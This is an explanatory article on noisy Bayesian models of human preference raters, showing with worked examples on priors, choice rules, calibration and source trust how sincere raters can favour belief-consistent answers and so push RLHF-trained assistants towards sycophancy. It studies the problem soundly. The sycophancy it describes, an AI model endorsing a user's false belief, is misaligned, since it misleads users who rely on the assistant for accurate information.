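# Noisy Bayesian rater models and the rationality of preferring answers that fit one's beliefs

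## What does a preference rater judge, and what is a Bayesian model of one?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. A *noisy Bayesian rater* is a simplified mathematical model of a person making such a judgement. The rater starts with an opinion, reads two answers that bear on the question without settling it, updates that opinion using the rules of probability, and picks the answer that now seems more likely to be right. The model offers one account of how raters who are neither vain nor careless could still encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency of an assistant to endorse a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is false.

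A user who has stopped lifting weights asks whether muscle turns into fat, and says they suspect it does. One answer agrees and describes unused muscle gradually turning into fat. The other correctly explains that muscle shrinks without exercise and fat may build up at the same time, but they are different tissues and neither becomes the other. The *rater*, the person who judges which answer is better, is not sure which is right. They have often heard the claim, have seen retired athletes lose muscle and gain fat, and have no textbook to check, but they still have to choose.

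### From one label to a trained assistant

The choice becomes a *preference label*, a record of the prompt, the two answers and which one the rater preferred. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes eight-step scales that developers then reduce to a choice between two. In an early project at the AI company Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) dropped the comparisons where the rater had picked the weakest available strength and weighted the rest equally. A rater who leaned moderately towards the muscle-to-fat answer and a rater who was certain of it could therefore produce the same label. The label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is better than the other one shown, but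 both may be wrong.

Training from human feedback classically has three stages. First, developers take a language model that only continues text and fine-tune it on example questions and answers, so that it responds as an assistant. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the labels, so an answer that raters usually preferred to another gets the higher score. Developers usually relate scores to labels with the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the difference between two answers' scores determines how often raters should prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of one point corresponds to 73 per cent of choices, and two points to 88 per cent. The trained reward model can then score answers that no rater has read.

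The last stage changes the assistant itself, which researchers call a *policy*, meaning a language model treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. Developers let it generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. They can also use the scores without further training by drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat both methods as forms of *optimisation pressure*, which grows with N in best-of-N and with a parameter, beta, in training. Neither method includes a check on whether muscle turns into fat, and the raters' view of the facts on a question like this reaches the policy only through the labels.

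Current practice is more varied than this outline. Some developers skip the separate reward model and update the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method that *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes alongside the standard one. Lambert says that learning from preferences is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that AI systems produce many of the preference labels. But leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Outsiders do not know the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models.

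### Belief, odds and Bayes' rule

The Bayesian model describes the rater's opinion of a claim as a *degree of belief*, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The rater's *prior* is their degree of belief before reading the answers. Suppose the rater's prior for "muscle turns into fat" is 0.7.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.7 to 0.3, or 7 to 3. The natural logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, is about 0.847. Log-odds are zero when the rater thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, positive when they think it is probably true, and negative when they think it is probably false.

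Reading the answers gives the rater evidence, in the form of an impression that one of them is more convincing. How much should that impression count? Suppose that on questions like this the true answer strikes such a rater as the more convincing one two times in three, whichever answer that happens to be. Now the rater reads both and finds the correction more convincing. The chance of that impression is 2/3 if the correction is right and 1/3 if muscle really does turn into fat. The *likelihood ratio* compares the two: the impression is half as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false, so the ratio is 1/2. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

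odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds fall from 7:3 to 7:6, or a probability of about 54 per cent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence, is −0.693, and adding it to the prior log-odds of 0.847 gives 0.154.

So the rater read the answers well and moved towards the truth by the right amount, but still thinks it slightly more likely than not that muscle turns into fat. If they mark the answer they consider more probably true, they mark the wrong one. The numbers are invented, but the formal model can be used to work out which other priors and strengths of evidence lead to the same result. The model defines what someone with this prior and this evidence ought to conclude. It doesn't require raters to do sums, and whether real people come close to this standard is an empirical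 question.

The Bradley-Terry model also uses log-odds. It equates the difference between two answers' scores with the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. These log-odds measure how often raters choose an answer, rather than how sure a single rater is about muscle and fat.

### What is noisy about the rater

"Noisy" describes the evidence, which is the rater's impression of the answers. That impression tracks the truth imperfectly, and in the example it favors the wrong answer one time in three. Even a careful rater can be misled, because a false answer can contain the same sort of detail as a well-informed one.

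Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, built comparisons of this kind from 266 misconceptions. They showed paid online workers two answers to each, one defending the misconception and one explaining why it is wrong, and told them not to check facts elsewhere. One misconception was that the sun looks yellow from space, and the false answer attributed the white sun in NASA's photographs to camera filters. A reader who knows little about space photography has some reason to be impressed. The workers tended to prefer the truthful answers, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The false answers were probably more misleading than most, because the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best.

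Misleading evidence can also affect ordinary labelling. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful and to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful. But they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

Research on preference data more often puts the noise elsewhere. In the standard set-up, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes, each rater attaches a hidden value to every answer, and a random disturbance at the moment of choice sometimes makes them pick the one they value less. The Bradley-Terry model follows from assuming a particular distribution for that disturbance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states a related assumption, that disagreement among raters is noise around one fixed preference, so enough labels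 will recover it. Noise can also come from lack of effort, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models raters whose effort varies, including some who label at random.

In all these accounts, the error enters between what the rater prefers and what the rater records. A noisy Bayesian rater records their conclusion faithfully, but the error enters earlier, between the facts and the rater's impression of them. This difference affects whether more data helps. Random slips in choosing pull the results towards an even split, but the better-liked answer stays ahead, so we can identify it from a large sample. If raters share a mistaken prior, however, the results do not tend to converge on the truth, even with a large sample of sincere labels.

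### Three reasons to prefer the agreeing answer

A rater who marks the muscle-to-fat answer may have judged it more likely to be true. They may instead have enjoyed seeing their own view confirmed, regardless of the quality of the argument. Or they may have known the answer was false but chosen it out of politeness to the user, because the correction seemed brusque. The noisy Bayesian rater model covers only judgments of truth. Enjoyment and politeness may well be common, but they need a different model.

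*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that a label records which answer won but not why, so the data will not show which reason was at work. Shapira and colleagues distinguish raters who favour an answer because it supports the user or saves the user's face from raters who favour it because it matches their own beliefs, which they call self-agreement. But self-agreement, as they describe it, does not separate judging an answer true from enjoying it, and whether the rater is being rational depends on which of these explains the preference.

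Changing the conditions would affect these reasons differently. Giving the rater a physiology textbook would lead someone who cared about truth to switch to the correction, but someone who was being polite would have no reason to switch. Deleting the user's remark that they suspect the answer is yes would remove most of the reason for politeness but leave the rater's own prior unchanged. A remedy that addresses one reason can therefore have no effect on another.

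Whether the Bayesian model fits also depends on what the rater takes the job to be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, raters who supply independent evidence about some fact, and raters who exercise authority as representatives of the public. The Bayesian model fits the second kind. Raters are asked for such evidence when they are told to say whether an answer is true, given what they know. If they are told instead to pick the answer they like, they are not being asked for evidence about a fact, and enjoying agreement would be a perfectly good reason for their choice.

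Real instructions are seldom so clear. Coyne cites OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT, which told raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying whose standard applied. Sharma and colleagues asked their workers only which answer was better. A rater could reason flawlessly about muscle and fat and still choose an answer for its tone. The Bayesian model excludes this possibility by assuming that raters label answers according to how true they judge them to be. That assumption is more plausible for a factual question with two equally courteous answers than for a request for comfort. Agreement can also be the right response, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses "sycophancy" only for agreement that the situation does not warrant.

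### The rater's belief and the user's belief

In the example, the user suspects that muscle turns into fat, and the rater gives that claim a probability of 0.7. The Bayesian model uses only the rater's belief, unless the rater treats the user's opinion as evidence. A *belief-consistent answer* is one whose conclusion the rater already thought more likely than not. For this rater, it is the answer that agrees with the user. For a rater who gave the claim a probability of 0.2, it would be the correction, and the same reasoning would work against sycophancy. If the user had rightly doubted the claim, a rater with a prior of 0.7 would have had reason to favour an answer that contradicted the user.

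*Label bias* is a systematic tilt in preference labels towards answers that fit the rater's beliefs, beyond what the evidence in the answers supports. It differs from sycophancy, but it pushes an assistant towards sycophancy on questions where raters tend to share the user's mistake.

How often raters share the belief a user states depends partly on who does the rating. Bai and colleagues had the same workers write the messages and choose between the replies, although someone paid to write messages may state a belief they do not hold. Sharma and colleagues separated the roles and expected this to make the feedback more reliable. Both arrangements are still used. Among the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compare, one contains votes by members of the public on answers to their own questions, and another contains judgments from annotators recruited in five countries to capture a range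 of values.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that reward models become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts also label the answers than when independent raters do, because prompt writers will favour answers that match their own misconceptions. Lambert lists the same choice among the open questions of data collection and notes that a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time, which is difficult unless the person who started it also chooses between the answers. Independent raters would help least with widespread errors, because they may have picked up the same false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat, from the same sources as the user.

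## Why would a rational rater who is unsure of the truth favour the answer that fits their prior?

A rater who has picked up the same false belief as the user can reward that belief while reasoning correctly. To work out how often this happens, call the two answers a and b, and suppose that exactly one of them is true. The rater's prior for a is p, and p is above one half, so a is the belief-consistent answer. Reading the answers gives the rater an impression with log-likelihood ratio L, which is positive when the impression favours a and negative when it favours b. By Bayes' rule,

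log-odds of a after reading = logit(p) + L

where logit(p) is the prior log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

This assumes that the rater's prior does not also influence the impression, since the prior would then be counted twice. It also treats the answers as anonymous text, so it ignores anything that their agreement with the rater's beliefs might suggest about their writers' competence.

### Picking the more probable answer

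The rater still has to turn a degree of belief into a choice. Under the *threshold rule*, they prefer a whenever logit(p) + L is positive, meaning that a now seems more likely than not. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, calls this policy maximising, because it gives the best chance of being right. Picking the less probable answer lowers that chance whatever the impression, so no other rule does better on average.

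With p = 0.8, the prior log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. The rater will choose b only if their impression is more than four times as probable when b is true as when a is true. A rater with no prior leaning would choose b on any evidence in its favour, however weak.

The threshold rule's error rate depends on how L varies. A convenient assumption is that L follows a normal distribution with variance d², whichever answer is true. Its mean is then d²/2 when a is true and −d²/2 when b is true. These means follow from the definition of L, by which an impression with L = 1 is e times as probable under a as under b, one with L = 2 is e² times as probable, and so on. Two normal curves with variance d² satisfy this at every point only if their means are d²/2 and −d²/2.

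The number d is the gap between the two means in standard deviations, and it measures how well the rater can tell a true answer from a false one by reading. A rater who ignored the prior would be right with probability Φ(d/2), a standard result that Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, also use. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a rater who does use the prior,

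probability of preferring a when a is true = Φ(d/2 + logit(p)/d)

probability of preferring a when a is false = Φ(logit(p)/d − d/2)

When p = 0.8 and d = 1, the rater prefers a in about 97 per cent of cases where it is true and 81 per cent of cases where it is false. If the rater's belief is right in 80 per cent of cases, their accuracy is about 81 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a rater who ignores the prior.

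Out of 1,000 questions of this kind, a is true in 800. The rater makes about 24 mistakes on those and 162 on the other 200. A rater who ignored the prior would make about 247 mistakes on the 800 and 62 on the 200. Using the prior therefore prevents more than 120 mistakes overall but adds about 100 on the questions where the belief is false. These extra mistakes fall on the same questions for everyone who shares the belief, which matters once developers pool the labels.

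Reading the answers adds very little to the rater's 81 per cent accuracy, because someone who always chose a without reading them would be right 80 per cent of the time. The rater's labels also favour a about 94 per cent of the time, although a is true only 80 per cent of the time.

Stronger evidence changes this, as the following figures for p = 0.8 show.

| Evidence strength, d | Right if ignoring the prior | Prefers a when a is true | Prefers a when a is false | Right overall |
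|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 99.9% | 99% | 80% |
| 1 | 69% | 97% | 81% | 81% |
| 2 | 84% | 95% | 38% | 89% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 15% | 95% |

In the cases that matter for sycophancy, a is false, and how strongly the labels favour a depends heavily on how informative the answers are. With a prior of 0.8, d has to exceed about 1.67 before the rater rejects the false answer more often than not. With evidence that strong, a rater with no prior leaning would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

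### When reading makes no difference to the label

The normal model allows an occasional impression strong enough to overturn any prior. If instead the rater's impression indicates only which answer is more convincing, and is right 70 per cent of the time, then L is either +0.847 or −0.847. A contrary impression therefore cannot outweigh a prior log-odds of 1.386. A supporting impression raises the rater's belief in a from 80 to 90 per cent and a contrary one lowers it to 63 per cent, so the rater chooses a in either case.

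They are right in 80 per cent of cases, compared with the 70 per cent they would get by following their impressions, but they are wrong every time a is false. A rational rater will favour the answer that fits their prior, whatever their impression, whenever the prior is higher than the accuracy of a two-valued impression. In the muscle example, too, the rater would have preferred the muscle-to-fat answer whichever answer had struck them as more convincing.

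The evidence does change the rater's opinion here, but a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater's confidence is 63 or 90 per cent.

People may not follow the threshold rule this strictly. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments in which participants had little or no useful memory to go on and could have avoided the most serious errors by following a simple decision rule. In one experiment, average rates of those errors stayed at 25 per cent or more despite feedback on every trial. In another, the researchers removed the study phase, so there was nothing to remember, and most participants still relied partly on information they knew to be useless. A real rater with a faint impression might likewise follow it more often than the threshold rule prescribes. The labels would then be less one-sided, but also somewhat less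 accurate if the prior is a good one.

### Choosing in proportion to belief

The other common choice rule is *probability matching*. A rater who thinks a is 70 per cent likely to be true chooses it 70 per cent of the time. With p = 0.8 and d = 1, a matching rater chooses a in about 83 per cent of the cases where it is true and 68 per cent of those where it is false. Their overall accuracy is about 73 per cent, below the threshold rater's 81 per cent, because they sometimes choose the answer they consider less probable.

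But matching keeps more of the evidence in the labels. In the two-valued example, the threshold rater always chose a, while a matching rater chooses it 90 per cent of the time after a supporting impression and 63 per cent after a contrary one. Across many questions with a prior of 0.8, a matching rater chooses a exactly 80 per cent of the time.

Matching also has a familiar mathematical form:

probability of preferring a = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit(p) + L))

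This is the Bradley-Terry curve, with the rater's log-odds after reading in place of the difference between two scores. Multiplying those log-odds by a constant k gives matching when k = 1 and approaches the threshold rule as k grows. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes a closely related curve, the Boltzmann distribution, as one of the most common ways to model noisy human feedback. Under this model, people usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

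In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the probability that a person prefers one output to another depends on the difference between the values that their beliefs assign to the two. The noisy Bayesian rater model adds an account of where those beliefs come from. A rater with a prior of 0.8 in favour of answer *a* assigns it a higher value than the other answer before reading it.

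McClelland notes that in many cases human and animal behaviour looks closer to matching than to maximising, although people clearly do maximise in some situations. Murray and colleagues tested matching by showing observers a light spot and a dark spot in visual noise, asking which came first, and repeating some trials exactly. Someone who matches chooses partly at random, so they should often contradict themselves when a difficult trial is repeated. Three practised observers were more consistent than matching predicts. The researchers found some evidence of the same in 22 inexperienced observers, but they leave open the possibility that beginners match. Judging faint spots is very different from judging claims about muscle and fat, so it remains unsettled which rule preference raters follow.

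A rater also seems to have little reason to match. *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* gives two circumstances in which matching can be the best policy: when animals compete for the same resources, and when they expect the probabilities to change as they learn. Neither applies to someone labelling a question once.

### Bias as a shifted criterion

*Signal detection theory* describes decisions based on ambiguous evidence. It separates how well someone can tell two possibilities apart, measured here by d, from how much evidence they require before choosing one of them, called their *decision criterion*. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the difference with mammograms. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent might detect 80 of every 100 cancers and raise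 a false alarm for 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If the same radiologist acted at 2 per cent, they might detect 95 cancers and raise 50 false alarms. They read the images equally well in both cases but require less evidence in the second.

The rater's criterion is the likelihood ratio above which they choose a. A criterion of 1 is unbiased in the technical sense, because someone using it picks whichever hypothesis makes the evidence more probable. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, point out that this maximises accuracy only when the two hypotheses are equally probable before seeing the evidence. When cancer is rare, for example, diagnosing it with a criterion of 1 produces many false alarms.

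The optimal criterion also depends on what is at stake:

optimal criterion = [P(b) / P(a)] × [B(b chosen, b true) + C(a chosen, b true)] / [B(a chosen, a true) + C(b chosen, a true)]

P(a) and P(b) are the prior probabilities that each answer is true, B is the benefit of a correct choice and C is the cost of a wrong one. Hahn and Harris print the ratio of priors inverted. The version here follows Swets and colleagues, whom they cite, and correctly lowers the criterion for an answer that was probable in advance.

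If all the benefits and costs are equal, a prior of 0.8 gives a criterion of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. The natural logarithm of 1/4 is −1.386, so this is the threshold rule again. A rater who prefers a when their impression slightly favours b is therefore biased in the technical sense, but is also using the most accurate rule available. Their labels also show label bias.

The rater should shift further when the evidence is poorer. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* expresses the optimal shift in standard deviations of the evidence. For this rater, the shift is logit(p)/d, which is 1.39 when d = 1 and 0.46 when d = 3.

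The stakes can cancel the effect of the prior. Suppose endorsing a falsehood is four times as bad as rejecting a truth, and correct choices bring no separate benefit. The second part of the formula becomes 4, the criterion rises from 1/4 to 1, and the rater should judge the answers as if they had no prior leaning. A developer worried about sycophancy might want stakes like these, but a rater asked only which answer is better would have to guess at them. So the case for favouring the belief-consistent answer holds for a rater who wants to be right as often as possible, and who therefore treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad.

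Experiments suggest that people shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, which had about 200 participants in each of five conditions, people shifted their criterion in every condition, but always by less than would have maximised their rewards. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* reports a similar shortfall when the probabilities changed over time. The shortfall was larger when participants chose between two alternatives than when they set the criterion themselves, and probability matching is one possible explanation. If raters behave this way, their preference labels will lean towards their priors less than they would under the threshold rule.

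Statisticians also use "bias" to mean the average difference between an estimate and the true value, and an estimate that is biased in this sense can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Hahn and Harris give the example of estimating what share of a population will catch a disease. The share in a random sample is an unbiased estimate, but it varies a good deal when the sample is small. A Bayesian estimate based on the starting assumption that every possible share is equally likely is biased, but it varies less from sample to sample. For samples of 5, 10 and 20 people, the lower variation more than makes up for the bias, so the Bayesian estimate has a lower mean squared error on average.

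Hahn and Harris find that psychologists have used the word "bias" even more loosely, sometimes for a systematic error and sometimes for any selective process, whether or not it leads to mistakes. By their own test, a bias is harmful if it causes errors on average, over a broad range of cases, and reduces accuracy. The rater with a prior of 0.8 and d = 1 is right only 19 per cent of the time when tested on their false beliefs. But over all the beliefs they hold with that confidence, they do better than someone who ignores the prior, provided that about 80 per cent of those beliefs are true.

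### What if the prior is overconfident?

That condition is called *calibration*. A person is well calibrated if, over the long run, 80 per cent of the claims they consider 80 per cent likely are true, and likewise for every other level of confidence. McClelland warns that Bayes' formula gives valid results only when the quantities put into it are accurate, and people's confidence often isn't. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that, on moderately difficult questions, people are typically right only 75 per cent of the time when they give a probability of 90 per cent.

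Suppose a rater is overconfident in this way, with a prior of 0.9 for beliefs that are true 75 per cent of the time, and d = 1. They label 76 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 78 per cent if they used a calibrated prior of 0.75 and 69 per cent if they ignored the prior. But when the belief is false, they prefer the false answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the calibrated rater. A check of overall accuracy could easily miss this overconfidence, even though it makes their labels nearly useless for correcting misconceptions.

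A poorly calibrated prior can make a rater less accurate. At d = 1, a rater with a prior of 0.9 would be more accurate ignoring it if fewer than 68 per cent of such beliefs are true. At d = 2, the break-even point rises to 73 per cent, because a rater with better evidence loses more accuracy by overriding that evidence.

People tend to be most overconfident on the hardest questions and are often underconfident on very easy ones. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. A rater who labels pairs without learning which answers were true does not get this feedback.

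A rater who is well calibrated in daily life may still be badly calibrated on the prompts they receive. McClelland describes a similar problem in reading experiments. People may rely on how common each word is in ordinary text, which helps in everyday reading but leads to mistakes when the experimenter has chosen words without regard to frequency.

The misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used are an extreme case, since the popular belief is false every time. At d = 1, a rater who held each of those beliefs with a probability of 0.8 would be right on 19 per cent of the pairs, while one who ignored the prior would be right on 69 per cent. On ordinary prompts, a rater's beliefs are presumably true more often than in that collection but less often than in daily life. At d = 1, a prior of 0.8 makes the labels more accurate only if more than about 64 per cent of the beliefs held with that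 confidence are true among the prompts the rater sees. A rater who knew that the prompts were a collection of misconceptions ought to lower their prior, but one who has only the prompt and two answers may have no way of knowing.

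## Why does agreement make the source of an answer look more competent?

The calculations so far have ignored where the two answers came from. But a rater who doesn't know how competent the sources are can learn about them from their answers. For example, if a visitor asks a stranger for directions and the stranger is right about the one street the visitor knows, the visitor has reason to trust the rest of the route.

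A judge who has a belief rather than knowledge can reason the same way. If the belief is well founded, an accurate source will rarely contradict it, because an accurate source does so only when the belief is false. An inaccurate source will also contradict it by mistake. Agreement is therefore some evidence of the source's competence, and disagreement is some evidence against it.

### Updating on the claim and the source together

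Suppose a judge gives a claim a prior of 0.9. A source will say whether the claim is true, and the judge thinks the source is equally likely to be always right or right 70 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the judge should expect the following:

| Source | Agrees, claim true | Agrees, claim false | Disagrees, claim true | Disagrees, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 450 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
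| Right 70% of the time | 315 | 15 | 135 | 35 |

The source agrees with the judge in 780 cases and is perfect in 450 of them, so agreement raises the probability that the source is perfect from 0.5 to about 0.58. The source disagrees in 220 cases and is perfect in only 50 of them, so disagreement lowers that probability to about 0.23. The judge's belief in the claim also rises to about 0.98 after agreement (765 of 780 cases) and falls to about 0.61 after disagreement (135 of 220).

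More generally, a source that is right with probability q agrees with a belief held at p with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This increases with q only if p is above one half, and it increases faster when p is higher. A rater with no prior leaning learns nothing about a source from its verdict. The rater who gave the muscle-to-fat claim a prior of 0.7 would learn a little, since agreement would raise the probability that the source is perfect to 0.55 and disagreement would lower it to 0.42.

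*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) represents this situation as a small network in which the truth of the claim and the reliability of the source both influence what the source reports. The report's strength as evidence is still a likelihood ratio, but each likelihood is now an average over the kinds of source the judge thinks possible. In the example, the source is right 85 per cent of the time on average, so the ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, in favour of whatever the source says.

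That ratio doesn't depend on the judge's prior for the claim. Someone who gave the same claim a probability of 0.1 should also treat the report as evidence with a ratio of 5.7, but should become less confident that the source is competent. So two reasonable people who disagree about the claim can end up disagreeing about the source's competence as a result, but this gives them no reason to weigh its one report differently.

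The rater's opinion of the source starts to matter when the source makes another claim. A source that agreed with the rater has an 87 per cent chance of being right on a new, unrelated question, compared with 77 per cent for one that disagreed. A long answer to a single prompt can contain many such claims.

The difference in apparent competence is larger when a preference rater compares two answers that contradict each other. Suppose that two independent sources, each equally likely to be perfect or 70 per cent accurate, disagree about a claim that the rater believes with probability 0.9. Their reports cancel out, so the rater's belief in the claim stays at 0.9. But the rater should now think that the source that agrees with this belief is perfect with probability 0.53, and the other source with probability 0.06. If the answers also contain details that the rater knows nothing about, the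 rater should expect about 86 per cent of them to be right in the agreeing answer and 72 per cent in the other. This gives a rater who is asked which answer is better overall a further reason to choose the agreeing one.

This further reason applies only if the answers come from separate sources. If the rater knows that one model produced both, the contradiction shows that the model isn't perfect, and its two answers deserve equal trust on the other details. The rater has reason to trust one answer more on those details only if they think that some of the model's answers are better informed than others.

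### Does the judge expect to become more confident?

If agreement makes a source look better and disagreement makes it look worse, it may seem that the judge's beliefs will protect themselves and grow stronger with every source consulted. With exact updating, the judge cannot expect this to happen. In the example, belief in the claim ends at 0.98 in 780 cases and at 0.61 in 220, and the average is

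0.78 × 0.981 + 0.22 × 0.614 = 0.90

which is the prior. Disagreement is less common than agreement but moves the belief further. The probability that the source is perfect likewise averages back to 0.5.

The result holds for any evidence. Each updated belief, multiplied by the probability of the evidence that produces it, is the probability that the claim is true and that evidence appears. Adding these products over all the possible evidence gives the current probability that the claim is true. The belief is therefore a *martingale*, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its present value.

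This gives a test for faulty updating. Judges aren't following Bayes' rule if they can predict that reading more will, on average, make them surer of what they already think. For example, a judge might mark a source down for disagreeing and then use the lower mark to discount that same disagreement. This counts the prior twice and, on average, makes the judge surer of their existing view.

Passing the test doesn't show much, however, because the average uses the judge's own probabilities. On average, the judge's belief rises from 0.90 to 0.93 if the claim is true and falls to 0.67 if it is false. So exact updating moves the judge towards the truth on average in both cases, even though they think less of the sources that contradict them.

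Choices can also drift even when beliefs don't. Both 0.98 and 0.61 are above one half, so the judge will call the claim true whatever the source says, just like the rater with two-valued impressions.

### How scientists judge research they agree with

Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) examined how agreement affects trained judges. The first study used 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. As MacCoun recounts in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (1998), Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed the students research of high or low quality. They rated studies more favourably when the results agreed with their new beliefs, and the effect was larger for those with strong beliefs.

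This fits the Bayesian account, in which a stronger prior makes agreement more informative about the source. The fictitious issues also help rule out other explanations, since the students had no career or reputation invested in either side. According to *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (Kaplan, 2009), the difference in ratings did not come from harsh criticism of the disagreeing studies. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical when they don't.

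Koehler's second study concerned a real dispute, over extrasensory perception (ESP). He mailed 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whose addresses came from each camp's organisations, a report of an invented but representative ganzfeld experiment, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify an image that someone elsewhere is concentrating on. A blog post on the paper, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), gives return rates of 38 and 30 per cent, or roughly 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics.

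Each report paired good or bad methods with positive or negative results. The methods differed in how the experimenters randomised the images, how they separated sender from receiver, and whether the people scoring the matches knew the right answer. Some parapsychologists received a report with no results. Everyone answered nine questions on a seven-point scale and then wrote comments.

Both camps gave better ratings to experiments whose results matched their views. The effect was stronger among the sceptics, which MacCoun finds intriguing, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it may be due to chance. The comments followed a different pattern from the ratings. Most were negative, and the good studies did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the bad ones. The sceptics criticised the good study less than the bad one, while the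 parapsychologists were equally critical of both.

In both studies, agreement affected general judgements, such as overall methodological quality, more than specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. A Bayesian judge would show the same pattern. The report describes the randomisation, so the results add little information about it. But overall quality also depends on mistakes that nobody wrote down, and a surprising result makes it more likely that such mistakes occurred. The pattern could also arise without this inference, because a vague question leaves more room for raters' feelings about the conclusion to affect their ratings.

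Koehler's own Bayesian analysis found that rating agreeing studies more highly may be defensible if, as in the worked example, the scientist thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than false and that good studies reach true conclusions more often than bad ones. MacCoun says the prior leaves this framework open to personal bias, since a judgement remains defensible as long as the judge assesses the strength of the evidence soundly and combines it coherently with the prior. But he reads much of the research as showing that people also misjudge the strength of the evidence itself, which can't be justified by their priors.

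Koehler also argued against adopting a Bayesian approach to scientific judgement in practice, and his paper includes evidence that scientists endorse norms of impartiality. The approach can cause problems when other people use the ratings. If a reviewer marks a study down partly because its result seems unlikely, and an editor with the same prior reads the review and marks the study down again for the same reason, the prior counts twice. The editor needs the reviewer's assessment of the methods separately from their opinion of the conclusion. A preference label has the same defect, because it doesn't separate the rater's prior from their reading of the answers.

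The ESP study also shows a limit of the Bayesian defence. Parapsychologists and sceptics both treated agreement with their beliefs as a sign of a study's quality, but they can't both have had well-founded priors. Each camp may have reasoned correctly from its priors, yet one of them favoured the worse studies as a result.

More training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, report that beliefs about a hypothesis influenced people's evaluations of hypothetical results, especially those of psychological scientists, even though graduate students and faculty were the only participants who recognised weak experimental results.

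### What would an incompetent source have said?

How much agreement reveals about a source depends on what an incompetent source would say instead. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) make this explicit in a model from their book *Bayesian Epistemology*. A reliable source in their model reports a claim if and only if the claim is true. An unreliable one behaves like a randomiser, reporting the claim with a fixed probability r whether or not it is true. The judge doesn't know which kind of source they have, and updates on its reliability as the reports come in. If h is the prior for the claim and ρ is the prior probability that the source is reliable, then

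probability of a reliable source after a positive report = hρ / (hρ + (1 − ρ)r)

This is higher than ρ only when h is greater than r. Agreement is therefore evidence of a source's competence only if the judge thinks the claim is more likely to be true than an incompetent source is to assert it.

This condition can fail for popular misconceptions. Suppose the rater, whose prior for the muscle-to-fat claim is 0.7, realises that nine in ten people who know nothing about physiology would repeat it. If they initially thought a reliable source and a randomiser equally likely, hearing the claim should lower their probability of a reliable source from 0.5 to 0.44, because they expect the claim more often from an uninformed source than from a reliable one.

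Independent reports can also lead the judge to trust a source they at first distrusted. In the 0.9 example, one contradiction cut the probability of a perfect source to 0.23. If a second, independent source of the same uncertain quality also contradicts the claim, the judge's belief in the claim falls to 0.22, and the probability that the first source is perfect recovers to 0.46. A third contradiction raises that probability to 0.56, higher than at the start.

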